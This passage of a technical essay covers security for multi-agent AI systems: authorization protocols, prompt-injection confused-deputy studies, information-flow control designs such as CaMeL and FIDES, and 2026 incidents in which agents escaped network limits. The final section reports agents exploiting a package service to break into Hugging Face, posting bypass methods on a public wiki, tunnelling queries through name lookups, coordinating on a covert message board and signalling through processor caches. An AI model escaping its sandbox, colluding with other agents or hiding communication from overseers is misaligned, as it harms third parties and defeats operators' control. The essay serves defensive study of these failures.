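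Version 1.0, released in March 2026, lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorization. For example, if a coding agent asks a research agent to look something up, the research agent can pause if it needs a login for a paid database.

1. The researcher marks its task as needing authorization and explains why.
2. The coder can't grant this, so it marks its own task the same way.
3. The request moves up until it reaches a program that can ask the user.
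4. If the user agrees, the login should go to the researcher over a separate channel. As Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, points out, every agent in the chain could read a credential that came back through it.

The protocol specifies little about what the user has agreed to. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes the current draft of the specification, which leaves the scope, lifetime and revocation of an approval to each implementation, the credential issuer or an extension. An agent is not allowed to assume that an approval covers later messages on the same task.

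Network restrictions have a bigger gap. An agent pauses when it lacks the authority for a step. The researcher agent already has web access, so it has no reason to pause before putting the coder agent's words in a search query, and it never asks the user.

A filter between the two agents would also have trouble identifying the requested operation. An MCP call names the tool, so a filter can block web searches and allow spell-checking. With an A2A request, the called agent infers the operation from free text, so a filter would have to interpret that text the same way.

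AGNTCY, which develops identity software for agents, argues for a new token that would name the user, the chain of agents, the task and the permitted actions. Each agent could pass on only part of its authority. This would combine Quire's list of callers with the shrinking permissions of IPC Inspection. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet, and it stands to benefit if the idea succeeds, but the specification does have the gap it describes. If the coder's lack of web access limited the whole chain, the researcher would have to refuse the coder's questions, much as the mail app in the Android example could no longer send the user's note.

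### Android's App Functions

Android apps can now act as tool servers for an assistant on the phone. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find a recipe that Lisa emailed and add its ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant searches the mail app, picks out the ingredients and adds them to the list. Data moves from the mail app to the shopping app through the assistant, even though the two apps never contact each other.

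To offer a function, a developer declares it in the app, and Android adds it to an index. An assistant needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to find and call it. When the assistant calls the function, Android wakes the app to run it, according to Android Developers. The app can return text or give the caller temporary access to other content, such as a file.

Suppose a notes app has no INTERNET permission but offers a function that lists notes. An assistant with network access can call that function and send the result to a model on a server. The Android Developers documentation describes a permission for the caller, but no rule based on whether the called app has network access. The notes app's developer has to offer the function, so both developers have agreed to the exchange, but the user who chose an offline notes app may not have.

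App Functions require Android 16 or later and remain experimental. In May 2026, Google was still testing the connection to its Gemini assistant with a selected group.

Administrators can turn off App Functions on company devices, and according to Android Developers, the functions never return data from a work profile. Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* reports that this control dates from Android 16 and that assistants can read data from the personal profile by default. As of June 2026, Google had not added the control to its Android Management API, so a company needed management software that could set it directly on the device. A separate policy covers agents that automate an app's workflows, so an administrator who wants to stop an assistant from collecting data has to consider both.

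### A coder, a researcher and a reporter

Suppose a company uses three agents. The coder works on private source code and has no network access. The researcher can search the web and open pages. The reporter emails progress reports to clients, but doesn't read incoming mail. The coder and the reporter share a workspace. Drawn as a graph, the system has these arrows:

- coder → researcher, for questions, and researcher → coder, for answers
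- coder → reporter, for a summary of the work
- researcher → reporter, for findings
- coder → workspace, for files, and workspace → reporter, for attachments
- researcher → outside, for web requests
- reporter → outside, for email

The coder's data has four ways out:

1. coder → researcher → outside
2. coder → reporter → outside
3. coder → researcher → reporter → outside
4. coder → workspace → reporter → outside

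The graph leaves out the model and the user. If the coder's model runs at a provider, the connection to that provider is a fifth route, and the coder's answers on the user's screen are a sixth. The company has to deal with both separately, however it arranges the agents.

Restricting all three agents, as in Lampson's transitivity rule, closes the four routes, but the company loses its web research and automatic email.

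A less drastic arrangement lets data move only inwards. The user gives the researcher its task, and the researcher passes findings to the coder and the reporter. The company removes the arrows from the coder to the other two agents and from the workspace to the reporter. The coder can then use the researcher's findings but can't ask a follow-up question, and the user has to write any email about the code. The coder also must not control when or how often the researcher runs, because it could use that to send a signal. Instructions planted in a web page can still lead the coder to damage files, but the coder can't send the code out through either agent.

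The company could instead keep the calls and limit them to fixed choices. The coder picks one of 16 prepared questions for the researcher or one of 16 prepared status messages for the reporter, and the reporter no longer reads the workspace. If a call offers n choices, k calls can carry at most

k × log₂ n bits.

If each call lets an agent choose one of 16 options, it can carry 4 bits, so 1,000 calls can carry 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. Sending a six-digit code takes five calls, a 256-bit key takes 64, and a 2,000-byte note takes 4,000. A limit of 20 calls per task would prevent the agent from sending the whole key in one task, but not the code.

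| Arrangement | What can leave through the other agents | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict all three | nothing | web research and automatic email |
| Data moves only inwards | nothing | the coder's questions and emails about its work |
| One of 16 choices per call | 4 bits a call | free-form questions and reports |

The formula counts only the information in the choice itself. The coder can send more information by varying when it makes a call, or by not making one. But outsiders can learn from the choice only if they see it. A client who receives a status email sees it, while a prepared search may be visible only to the search company.

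An agent can also reveal a lot through small answers that it gives willingly. In one experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), separate questions about a professor's availability revealed the schedule for a whole week. A yes or no for each of 40 working hours is only 40 bits. The professor's agent also named the events on the calendar in every run, which a fixed yes-or-no format would have prevented.

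### Agents led to misuse other agents

A restricted agent can leak data without intending to, because text from an attacker can lead it to make requests that a more privileged agent carries out. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested this in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* on three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A malicious web page got the systems to run harmful code in 45 to 64 percent of attempts, averaged across models, and in every attempt for some combinations of model and framework. The attacks worked even when individual agents resisted ordinary prompt injection. Triedman and colleagues call the agents confused deputies because the agents passed on an attacker's request as if it were their own report.

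*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested agents that could use a terminal. Every model ran a malicious program when another agent asked it to. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners and refused only those that looked openly suspicious. One agent disclosed 124 email records. Felt and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem in Android apps, which rarely checked who was calling them.

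Checking the user's access rights doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) studies an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, with a database agent that can reach private data only if the user has the right to see it. An outsider can't get this data by asking directly, however clever the request, and so has to plant text in data that an agent will read later, when it may be working for a user with more rights.

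Triedman and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current ones. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (November 2026) used Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 as the orchestrator and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for the agents it delegated to. The researchers changed the product only to make the orchestrator delegate. They found that the weakest agent determined the system's error rate. Delegation did no further damage where the orchestrator already failed by itself. A company that upgrades only its main model may therefore gain little if cheaper agents still read the web pages or run the commands.

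### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known design rules are meant to prevent such attacks without relying on the model to recognise them. In June 2025, Willison proposed the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three is open to data theft, because prompt injection can get it to send the data out. Removing any one of them stops that attack.

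Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, says an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session unless a person supervises it. The properties are that it processes untrustworthy input, that it can access sensitive systems or private data, and that it can change things or communicate externally. The rule is broader than Willison's because it covers an agent that deletes files as well as one that leaks them.

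Willison welcomed this but objected that Meta treated the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if a web page tells it what to change. Meta's exception also brings back approval fatigue, because many useful agents need all three properties and would then depend on a person to approve their actions.

Both rules fail if a company applies them to each agent separately. The coder has private data, the researcher reads untrusted content, and both the researcher and the reporter communicate externally. No single agent has all three properties, but the group does. Content from a web page can reach the coder through the researcher, and the coder's reply can leave through the reporter.

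The rules can still work if the company includes the properties an agent gains through other agents. An agent counts as reading untrusted content if such content can reach it through any chain of calls or shared files. It counts as having private data if private data can reach it, and as communicating externally if its output can reach an agent that does.

| Agent | Willison's properties by itself | With all the arrows | With data moving only inwards |
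|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | private data | all three | private data, untrusted content |
| Researcher | untrusted content, external communication | all three | untrusted content, external communication |
| Reporter | external communication | all three | untrusted content, external communication |

When data moves only inwards, every agent passes Willison's test. The coder still breaks Meta's rule because it reads untrusted content, has private data and can change the code. The rule would require supervision, which makes sense because a person should review the changes before anyone uses them. Counting by session also needs care, because if an agent saves web content to memory, a later session that reads it has untrusted input even if it never opens a web page.

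Neither rule fits fixed choices well. The coder can still send 4 bits out with each call, and both rules treat that the same as sending an email attachment. Whether 4 bits a call is too much depends on what the coder knows, as with the six-digit code.

Both rules also assume that an agent will leak data only if an attacker misleads it through something it reads. But a network restriction may have to stop a program that sends data out by mistake or on purpose. Such a program needs only private data and a way to send it out, not untrusted content, so an agent can pass Willison's test even when a network restriction should stop it.

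## Tracking data across agent calls

Information-flow control checks the labels on data at every sink. A company can use it to keep source code from leaving any agent that holds it, whether the agent tries to send the code because of an attack, by mistake or on purpose. Researchers built operating systems on Denning's theory of information flow in the 2000s, and they have applied it to AI agents since at least 2024.

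### Labels on processes

HiStar, an operating system from 2006, tracks labels in its kernel, the only code that users have to trust fully. It also has no superuser, the account that can override every rule on an ordinary Unix system (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*).

A virus scanner, for example, has to read every private file, and on most computers it can also reach the network. On HiStar, the scanner can read a private file only by taking on the file's label, after which it can't send anything to the network or to the program that downloads its updates. A separate program of 110 lines starts the scanner, removes the label from its result and reports to the user. If those 110 lines are correct, the scanner can't leak the files.

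Flume brought process labels to Linux in 2007, with a monitor that controls ordinary channels such as pipes and sockets. In *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, Krohn and Tromer then examined whether Flume was secure, using noninterference as the standard.

Both systems label a whole process. That suits a virus scanner, but an AI agent may read a private file, a web page and a colleague's message in a single session. If all of these go into one model's context, everything the agent does afterwards has to carry all their labels. Newer designs therefore keep most of the data away from the model that decides what to do.

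### How labels combine and what a sink checks

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Microsoft's Costa, Köpf and colleagues give each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. The integrity label marks the data as untrusted if an attacker could have written it and trusted otherwise.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

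readers(x and y combined) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read a source file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a bug report. Then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either the file or the report is untrusted.

A sink then makes up to two checks. If R is the set of people who would receive x, the confidentiality check requires

R ⊆ readers(x).

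The integrity check allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. Without this check, an attacker may hijack the agent, but the confidentiality check still stops the agent from sending data to anyone who isn't on that data's list of readers.

### One document through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on Willison's idea of splitting an agent into two models. A planner decides what to do without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter that carries out the plan and records where every value came from.

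Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a contract to a client, whose address is in the meeting notes. Several people can edit the notes. The contract's label lists the user and the client as permitted readers.

1. The planner receives the request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the notes, finds the address, fetches the contract and emails it.
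2. The interpreter runs the first step and stores the notes in a variable, along with a record of their source. The planner never sees them.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model and asks for the client's address. Instructions hidden in the notes can make the model return the wrong address, but they can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes. It then fetches the contract along with its list of readers.
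5. Before it calls the email tool, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, which is an ordinary Python function, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The policy checks that the recipient is one of the contract's readers.

The policy allows an email to the client's address. If someone has put a stranger's address in the notes, the program runs the same steps but the policy blocks the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email would have let it through, because the sandbox checks only whether the agent may use that service.

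The last check works because the list of readers doesn't come from the notes. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a request that had no such independent list. A homeowner asked the agent to let in her daughter, whose ID was in a recent message, and text planted in the message got the agent to admit somebody else. A policy against using IDs from messages would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's request. CaMeL also needs an independent record of who may come in.

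Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, plus instructions an attacker has planted in the data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable share of the tasks.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completed. The completion rate with the checks on is more relevant to keeping data in, because without them nothing checks whether the contract's recipient is one of its permitted readers.

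### FIDES and its hidden variables

CaMeL's planner must write its program before seeing any results. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner choose one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than anything the planner has read, FIDES stores the data in a hidden variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that both designs keep untrusted text out of the planner's context, which leaves the planner more freedom in later steps.

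Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the contents of a hidden variable. For example, a user may ask the agent to read three emails and add a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES lets the planner query the quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, here yes or no, and forces the output to fit that type, so the planner receives only one bit. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the meeting details in a second hidden variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

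FIDES records an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from untrusted text and refuse a free-form sentence. This limits an attacker's influence, as the 16 prepared questions do in the coder's example. An email can still trigger a false "yes" and put a bogus meeting in the calendar, but it can't give the planner new instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, running everything five times. The table's first five columns of figures give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. The average weights the four environments equally. The last column excludes attacks that AgentDojo had wrongly counted as successful or harmful.

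| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 21 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. But it completed 34 points fewer than an agent without any protection. Some of this loss is intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is designed to prevent.

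A better model, OpenAI's o1, helped considerably. Under checks, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points, and without checks, FIDES trailed the ordinary agent by only 6.3 points. Both models are now old, so current ones probably lose less. Costa and colleagues give no figures for time or money, but they acknowledge the quarantined model adds delay and uses more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

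The zero in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targeted. A company that labels its own data has no list of the fields attackers will target, and any field it wrongly marks as trusted is open to attack. The researchers also left the fixed answer types out of this test, so the results don't show how well those work.

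### Mandatory access control between agents

CaMeL and FIDES were built around a single agent. SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, is designed to cover calls between agents too. It uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules that the programs under it can't change. SEAgent labels agents, tools and databases instead of individual values. A tool's label shows, for instance, whether the tool acts outside the system and whether it returns personal data.

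As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and result. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for paths that a policy forbids. Suppose a company forbids any path from a tool that returns private data to a tool that acts outside the system. The coder from the earlier example reads private source code and then asks the researcher a question, and the researcher tries to search the web. SEAgent finds the path from the code through both agents to the search tool and blocks the search, even though each agent used only its own tools.

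The graph doesn't show whether the question contained code, so this policy blocks every web search that follows from a question the coder asks after reading the code. To keep old data from blocking new work, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each user request. It restores only the earlier items that the next request needs, with their paths.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. On a benchmark with several agents, it did up to 10.7 percent better and used over 38 percent fewer tokens, with similar delays.

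SEAgent's developers wrote its policies for the kinds of attack they then tested, and SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches. One policy stops sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool, but web requests go through a different tool, which needs its own rule. A company that wants to keep its data from leaving should block calls to tools that act outside the system unless a policy allows them.

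### CaMeL agents that call each other

Running CaMeL on every agent isn't enough to prevent leaks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents. Text planted in a database reached the third agent as part of its instructions and caused it to email job applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had followed its own rules, but the third treated the agent that called it as its user, and CaMeL trusts whatever the user says.

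The researchers prove that this weakness affects any hierarchy of two or more agents in which a tool returns untrusted text, provided the agents can use one tool's result in a call to another tool. Running CaMeL on each agent still stops attacks that depend on hijacking a single agent. It blocked the OMNI-LEAK attack on a database agent in all five trials.

Multi-CaMeL divides each call between agents into an instruction, which the called agent's planner reads, and a set of variables, which the planner can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep the record of their origin when they pass to the next agent.

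Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on 949 attacked tasks each. They measured the cost on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, average | Change in tasks completed, five models | Change, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
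| None | 12.9% | baseline | baseline |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | −21.6 points | −13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | about −25 points | about −14 points |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so the benchmark can't show what multi-CaMeL adds for that model. The paper warns against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests.

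These experiments also ran without policies on where data may go. They show that planted text couldn't change what the agents did, but they didn't test whether an agent's own plan could send private data out. Adding such policies would probably block more tasks, as it did for CaMeL by itself.

### What the proofs cover

| System | What its designers prove | What the proof assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
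| CaMeL | no general theorem | relies on the interpreter to track every dependency |
| Multi-CaMeL | untrusted text can't add steps to any agent's plan | agents form a tree; the interpreter tracks every dependency |
| FIDES | an agent can't copy secret data directly to a sink that may not receive it | correct labels; no protection against inference from the agent's choices or timing |
| LLMbda | noninterference for every program in its language | ignores what an observer learns from whether a program finishes |

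FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which still permits some indirect leaks. For example, if the agent sends an email only when a bank balance is high, anyone who sees that an email was sent learns something about the balance, even if the email contains no figure. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference, which would prevent such leaks, would in practice mean forbidding outside calls once the agent has read anything secret. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracked private data on Android phones, made the same compromise. Their model also excludes the length and timing of network messages.

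FIDES also treats the user's own messages as trusted and, by default, public. A user who pastes a password into a request therefore gets no protection for it unless somebody has changed that default.

To get a stronger guarantee, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They checked their proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda did about as well as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

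They also found two leaks in CaMeL. Its interpreter can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step, a problem Fenton described in the 1970s. CaMeL also retries after a policy blocks an attempt, and each failure can reveal one more bit of a secret.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, including CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, accept the first criticism. Multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter and has the same flaw, so its guarantee currently holds only for programs whose dependencies the interpreter catches. In response to the second criticism, they say that multi-CaMeL doesn't retry. They also concede that older methods for confining programs may not be enough for agents that communicate strategically.

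### Labels that spread

Whenever an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label, so after enough steps the labels can block nearly everything. This could happen quickly in *ActPlane* (2026), which tracks labels in the operating system as an agent's programs start one another, use files and open connections. It never removes a label during a session, so an agent that opens a password file once will carry that file's label until the session ends.

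In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of sensitive data in a simulation without language models. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided the calls among five agents and marked some calls as sensitive. They counted the calls that produced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received such data.

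With four sensitive calls, the share of calls affected was about 5 percentage points higher when all messages went through a central coordinator than when agents that needed each other's results were linked directly. Using more agents reduced the spread, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But linking every pair of agents takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty, and the system has to monitor each one.

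Labels still spread to some extent under every arrangement, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove them. Their simulation assumed that an agent takes on the label of everything it receives. FIDES's hidden variables prevent much of this, so a system that uses them should lose less to label spread.

### Who may release data

On HiStar, the 110-line program had the right to remove a label. Agent systems also need a way to remove labels, and the designs differ in who decides when to do so.

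*SafeFlow* (2026) releases data at a sink only if the task requires the call and the recipient is authorised. A model's explanation can't remove a label, so an agent can't persuade the system to release data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise requires a policy to authorise every relaxation of a restriction. In LLMbda, each release must be explicit in the program, so a reviewer can find them all. Declaring data trustworthy doesn't make it public.

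SEAgent can ask the user instead. It shows the path the data would take and offers to block the call, allow it once or always allow that pattern. As with other approval prompts, users may click through in a hurry, and a single click on "always allow" can open a path permanently.

None of these methods fully prevents leaks through the coder's question to the researcher. A rule can check who would receive the question and whether the task needs it, but not whether a free-form question reveals private code. The company can limit the coder to fixed questions, have a person read each question, or accept some risk.

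### Text that a model has rewritten

A labelling system gives a model's output the labels of everything the model read, so a one-line summary in French is as restricted as the original. Unlike a filter on outgoing text, it doesn't depend on recognising private data after a model has reworded it.

This also restricts harmless text. If the model has a private file and a public manual in its context and answers only from the manual, the answer still gets the file's label. Some researchers try to identify which inputs influenced an answer, and Costa and colleagues say FIDES could support this, although they left it out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes graded labels that estimate how much information an output carries about its source. Either method would reduce unnecessary restrictions, but a wrong estimate could release private data.

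### Agents outside the tracked system

A label doesn't restrict a program that doesn't check it. If a CaMeL agent can run shell commands, the interpreter checks the call that starts a command, but the sandbox has to restrict what the command does next. *Operationalizing CaMeL* therefore presents CaMeL as an addition to sandboxing.

Data is harder to track once it goes to another company's agent. *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) describes DStar, a system that extends labels to several machines. DStar uses cryptography to protect the labels on the network and relies on each machine's operating system to enforce them. A company can't confirm that an outside agent enforces labels this way, so it should treat a call to that agent as a sink and count everyone the agent might contact as a recipient. It should send only public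 data to an agent that searches the web.

Multi-CaMeL doesn't yet cover every arrangement of agents inside one company either. It requires each agent to have a single caller, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory, message queues and direct exchanges between peer agents to later work. They suggest that there, too, passing data from one agent to another should never make it more trusted. Until somebody builds this, a file that the coder leaves in the shared workspace may reach the reporter without its label.

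## Agent tests in which network limits failed

Researchers have mostly tested systems such as CaMeL and FIDES on benchmarks. In 2026, AI companies and outside testers disclosed cases in which agents reached real systems during training or tests, against their operators' intentions. In several of these cases, the limit in force was not the one the operator had intended. The cases became public because something had gone wrong, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them without a count of similar runs that stayed within their limits.

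### Three OpenAI cases

The most serious case was a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents worked in isolated sandboxes with some of the usual safeguards off so that the company could measure how well they exploited software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install packages from an internal service that was connected to the internet. They exploited flaws in this service to send their own requests to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

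Agents had first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, during training. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. Staff who investigated an alert on 27 June advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop, and OpenAI began stopping it on 19 July.

Also starting in May, OpenAI agents left messages for one another on DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki. OpenAI had meant the agents only to read web pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), but they could also edit the wiki. Outside researchers counted roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits. The agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions, and kept posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages.

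On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. OpenAI had given it an offline copy of the web and meant to block the live internet. A proxy blocked the agent's direct request to a public chatbot, but the agent sent questions to a chatbot through name lookups, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). After a test question worked, the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen included clues from its task, and four asked for more ways to use the internet.

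### Tests without a working limit

Other incidents are weak evidence about whether network limits work, because no limit was in place. OpenAI (2026) describes two of them. Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model attacked the real site.

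The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. It relied on instructions to keep their attacks within a simulated network, but didn't explicitly tell them how they were allowed to use the open internet. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

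OpenAI calls the September gap a misconfiguration too, but in that case an active limit blocked the agent's web requests and did not cover another route.

| Case | Limit the operator intended | Limit in force | What the operator changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI evaluation, July | no internet; packages from an internal service | no direct connection, but the package service could reach the internet | removed the package service, cut outbound access, required virtual machines |
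| OpenAI agents on the German wiki, from May | reading the web but not writing to it | web access that also let agents post | ended live internet access in frontier training in October |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | no live internet | a block on web requests, with a gap for name lookups | stopped the run, paused similar work, added two layers of blocking |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | no internet | none | paused the tests and added safeguards |
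| Anthropic's evaluations | no contact with real organisations | misconfigured | later ended live internet access in internal tests |
| AISI's tests, July | attacks only on a simulated network | instructions, with the internet on | stopped the tests and isolated the machines |

### A permitted service is part of the boundary

In July, OpenAI's restriction covered the agents' own connections but left the package service online so it could download packages. The service had no harmful purpose, but its flaws let agents use its network access, which made it a confused deputy. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, OpenAI needed either to confine the service like the agents or to have good reason to trust that the agents couldn't exploit it.

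On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about and limited the requests that agents could make, but left the connection in place. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through another flaw. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the service from this research environment.

A package store filled by hand and without network access would have been much safer. Agents might still have broken into it, but they could not have used it to reach the internet.

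Operators can't easily remove every outside connection. According to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, OpenAI says that running and supervising its experiments requires some of them. After July, the company kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, then had its own agents attack the services involved. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited internet access. Because the agents searched many services, this is stronger evidence about permitted services in general than the July break-in, which was a single accident. OpenAI says it has since installed patches, tightened its network restrictions and told the vendors.

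An agent can get out through an exploitable flaw in any one permitted service, so each additional service raises the risk. Suppose each of ten services independently has a 5 percent chance of having such a flaw. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Adding layers of blocking lowers the risk, because traffic has to get past all of them. Two independent layers that each fail 5 percent of the time both fail at once only 0.25 percent of the time.

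The calculation for layers holds only if a failure in one layer doesn't weaken the other. If a package service can change its own firewall rules, an agent that takes over the service gets past both layers. OpenAI's plan therefore puts separate controls around the sandbox and the whole computing cluster, and prevents services from changing their own network limits.

Physically separating the data centres from the internet would go further, but research teams would have to work at data centres around the world. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the added security would justify the cost, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on Lowyat.NET.

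### Read access can include the power to write

Whether web access is read-only depends partly on the websites. To read a page, an agent has to send a request, and the site determines what that request does. A filter may block the usual ways of submitting text, but it can't account for how every site handles the requests it lets through. The wiki case shows that OpenAI's enforcement of read-only access, if any, was inadequate, but not how strict it was.

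OpenAI's technical report describes a similar failure. On 26 May, agents with centrally controlled web access used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

Besides letting data out, an edit to a public page stays on the site, where other agents can find it later. Agents that have no approved way to communicate can therefore use the page as a shared store. The edits also make work for the site's owner. DSEWiki's administrator, who had nothing to do with the test, had to delete thousands of its messages.

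OpenAI's offline copy of the web avoids both problems, because an agent that reads a stored page sends nothing to the site. This works only if the copy never fetches missing pages on request. Otherwise, the address the agent chose still goes out, as it does with a package mirror that downloads whatever an agent names. OpenAI's August plan allowed live fetching for some research workloads, case by case. In October, the company ended live internet access in the training of its most advanced models.

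An offline copy can't contain today's news or be used to test whether an agent handles a live website properly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI considers the internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". The remaining evaluations need another way to limit what agents can write.

### Isolation from the internet is not isolation from other agents

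OpenAI also meant to keep most of its agents isolated from one another. But many could write to the same package service using the same credential. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. More notes followed, and agents came to use the service as a message board. In its August report on the July incident, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, said about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

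The board made one agent's discovery available to all the others. For example, an agent that found exposed Hugging Face credentials posted them for agents in later evaluations to use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents mostly discussed tasks they couldn't solve. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198.

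Messages also changed what agents did. One agent paused because it judged an action outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, but enough others continued.

When OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, it erased the board without fully understanding the board's importance. Agents had made a new one by 8 July. Files also remained after the runs that created them ended. On 19 July, agents using a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the service.

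Two runs that can both read and write the same store are not isolated by Goguen and Meseguer's standard of noninterference, even if neither has internet access. An operator can fix this by giving each run its own copy of the packages and deleting that copy afterwards.

Leaks through shared hardware are harder to prevent. OpenAI's attacking agents sent messages between isolated environments by changing how quickly a processor's cache responded, which is the kind of covert channel Multics engineers described. ynet reports that researchers had asked the agents to get around the protections, and in most of the communication tests had pointed them to possible channels or given them a method. This shows that the channel works, but not that an agent would find it unprompted. OpenAI has added monitoring for attempts to collaborate. Running sensitive tasks on separate machines would remove the shared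 cache, but would use hardware less efficiently.

### Testing from inside before each run

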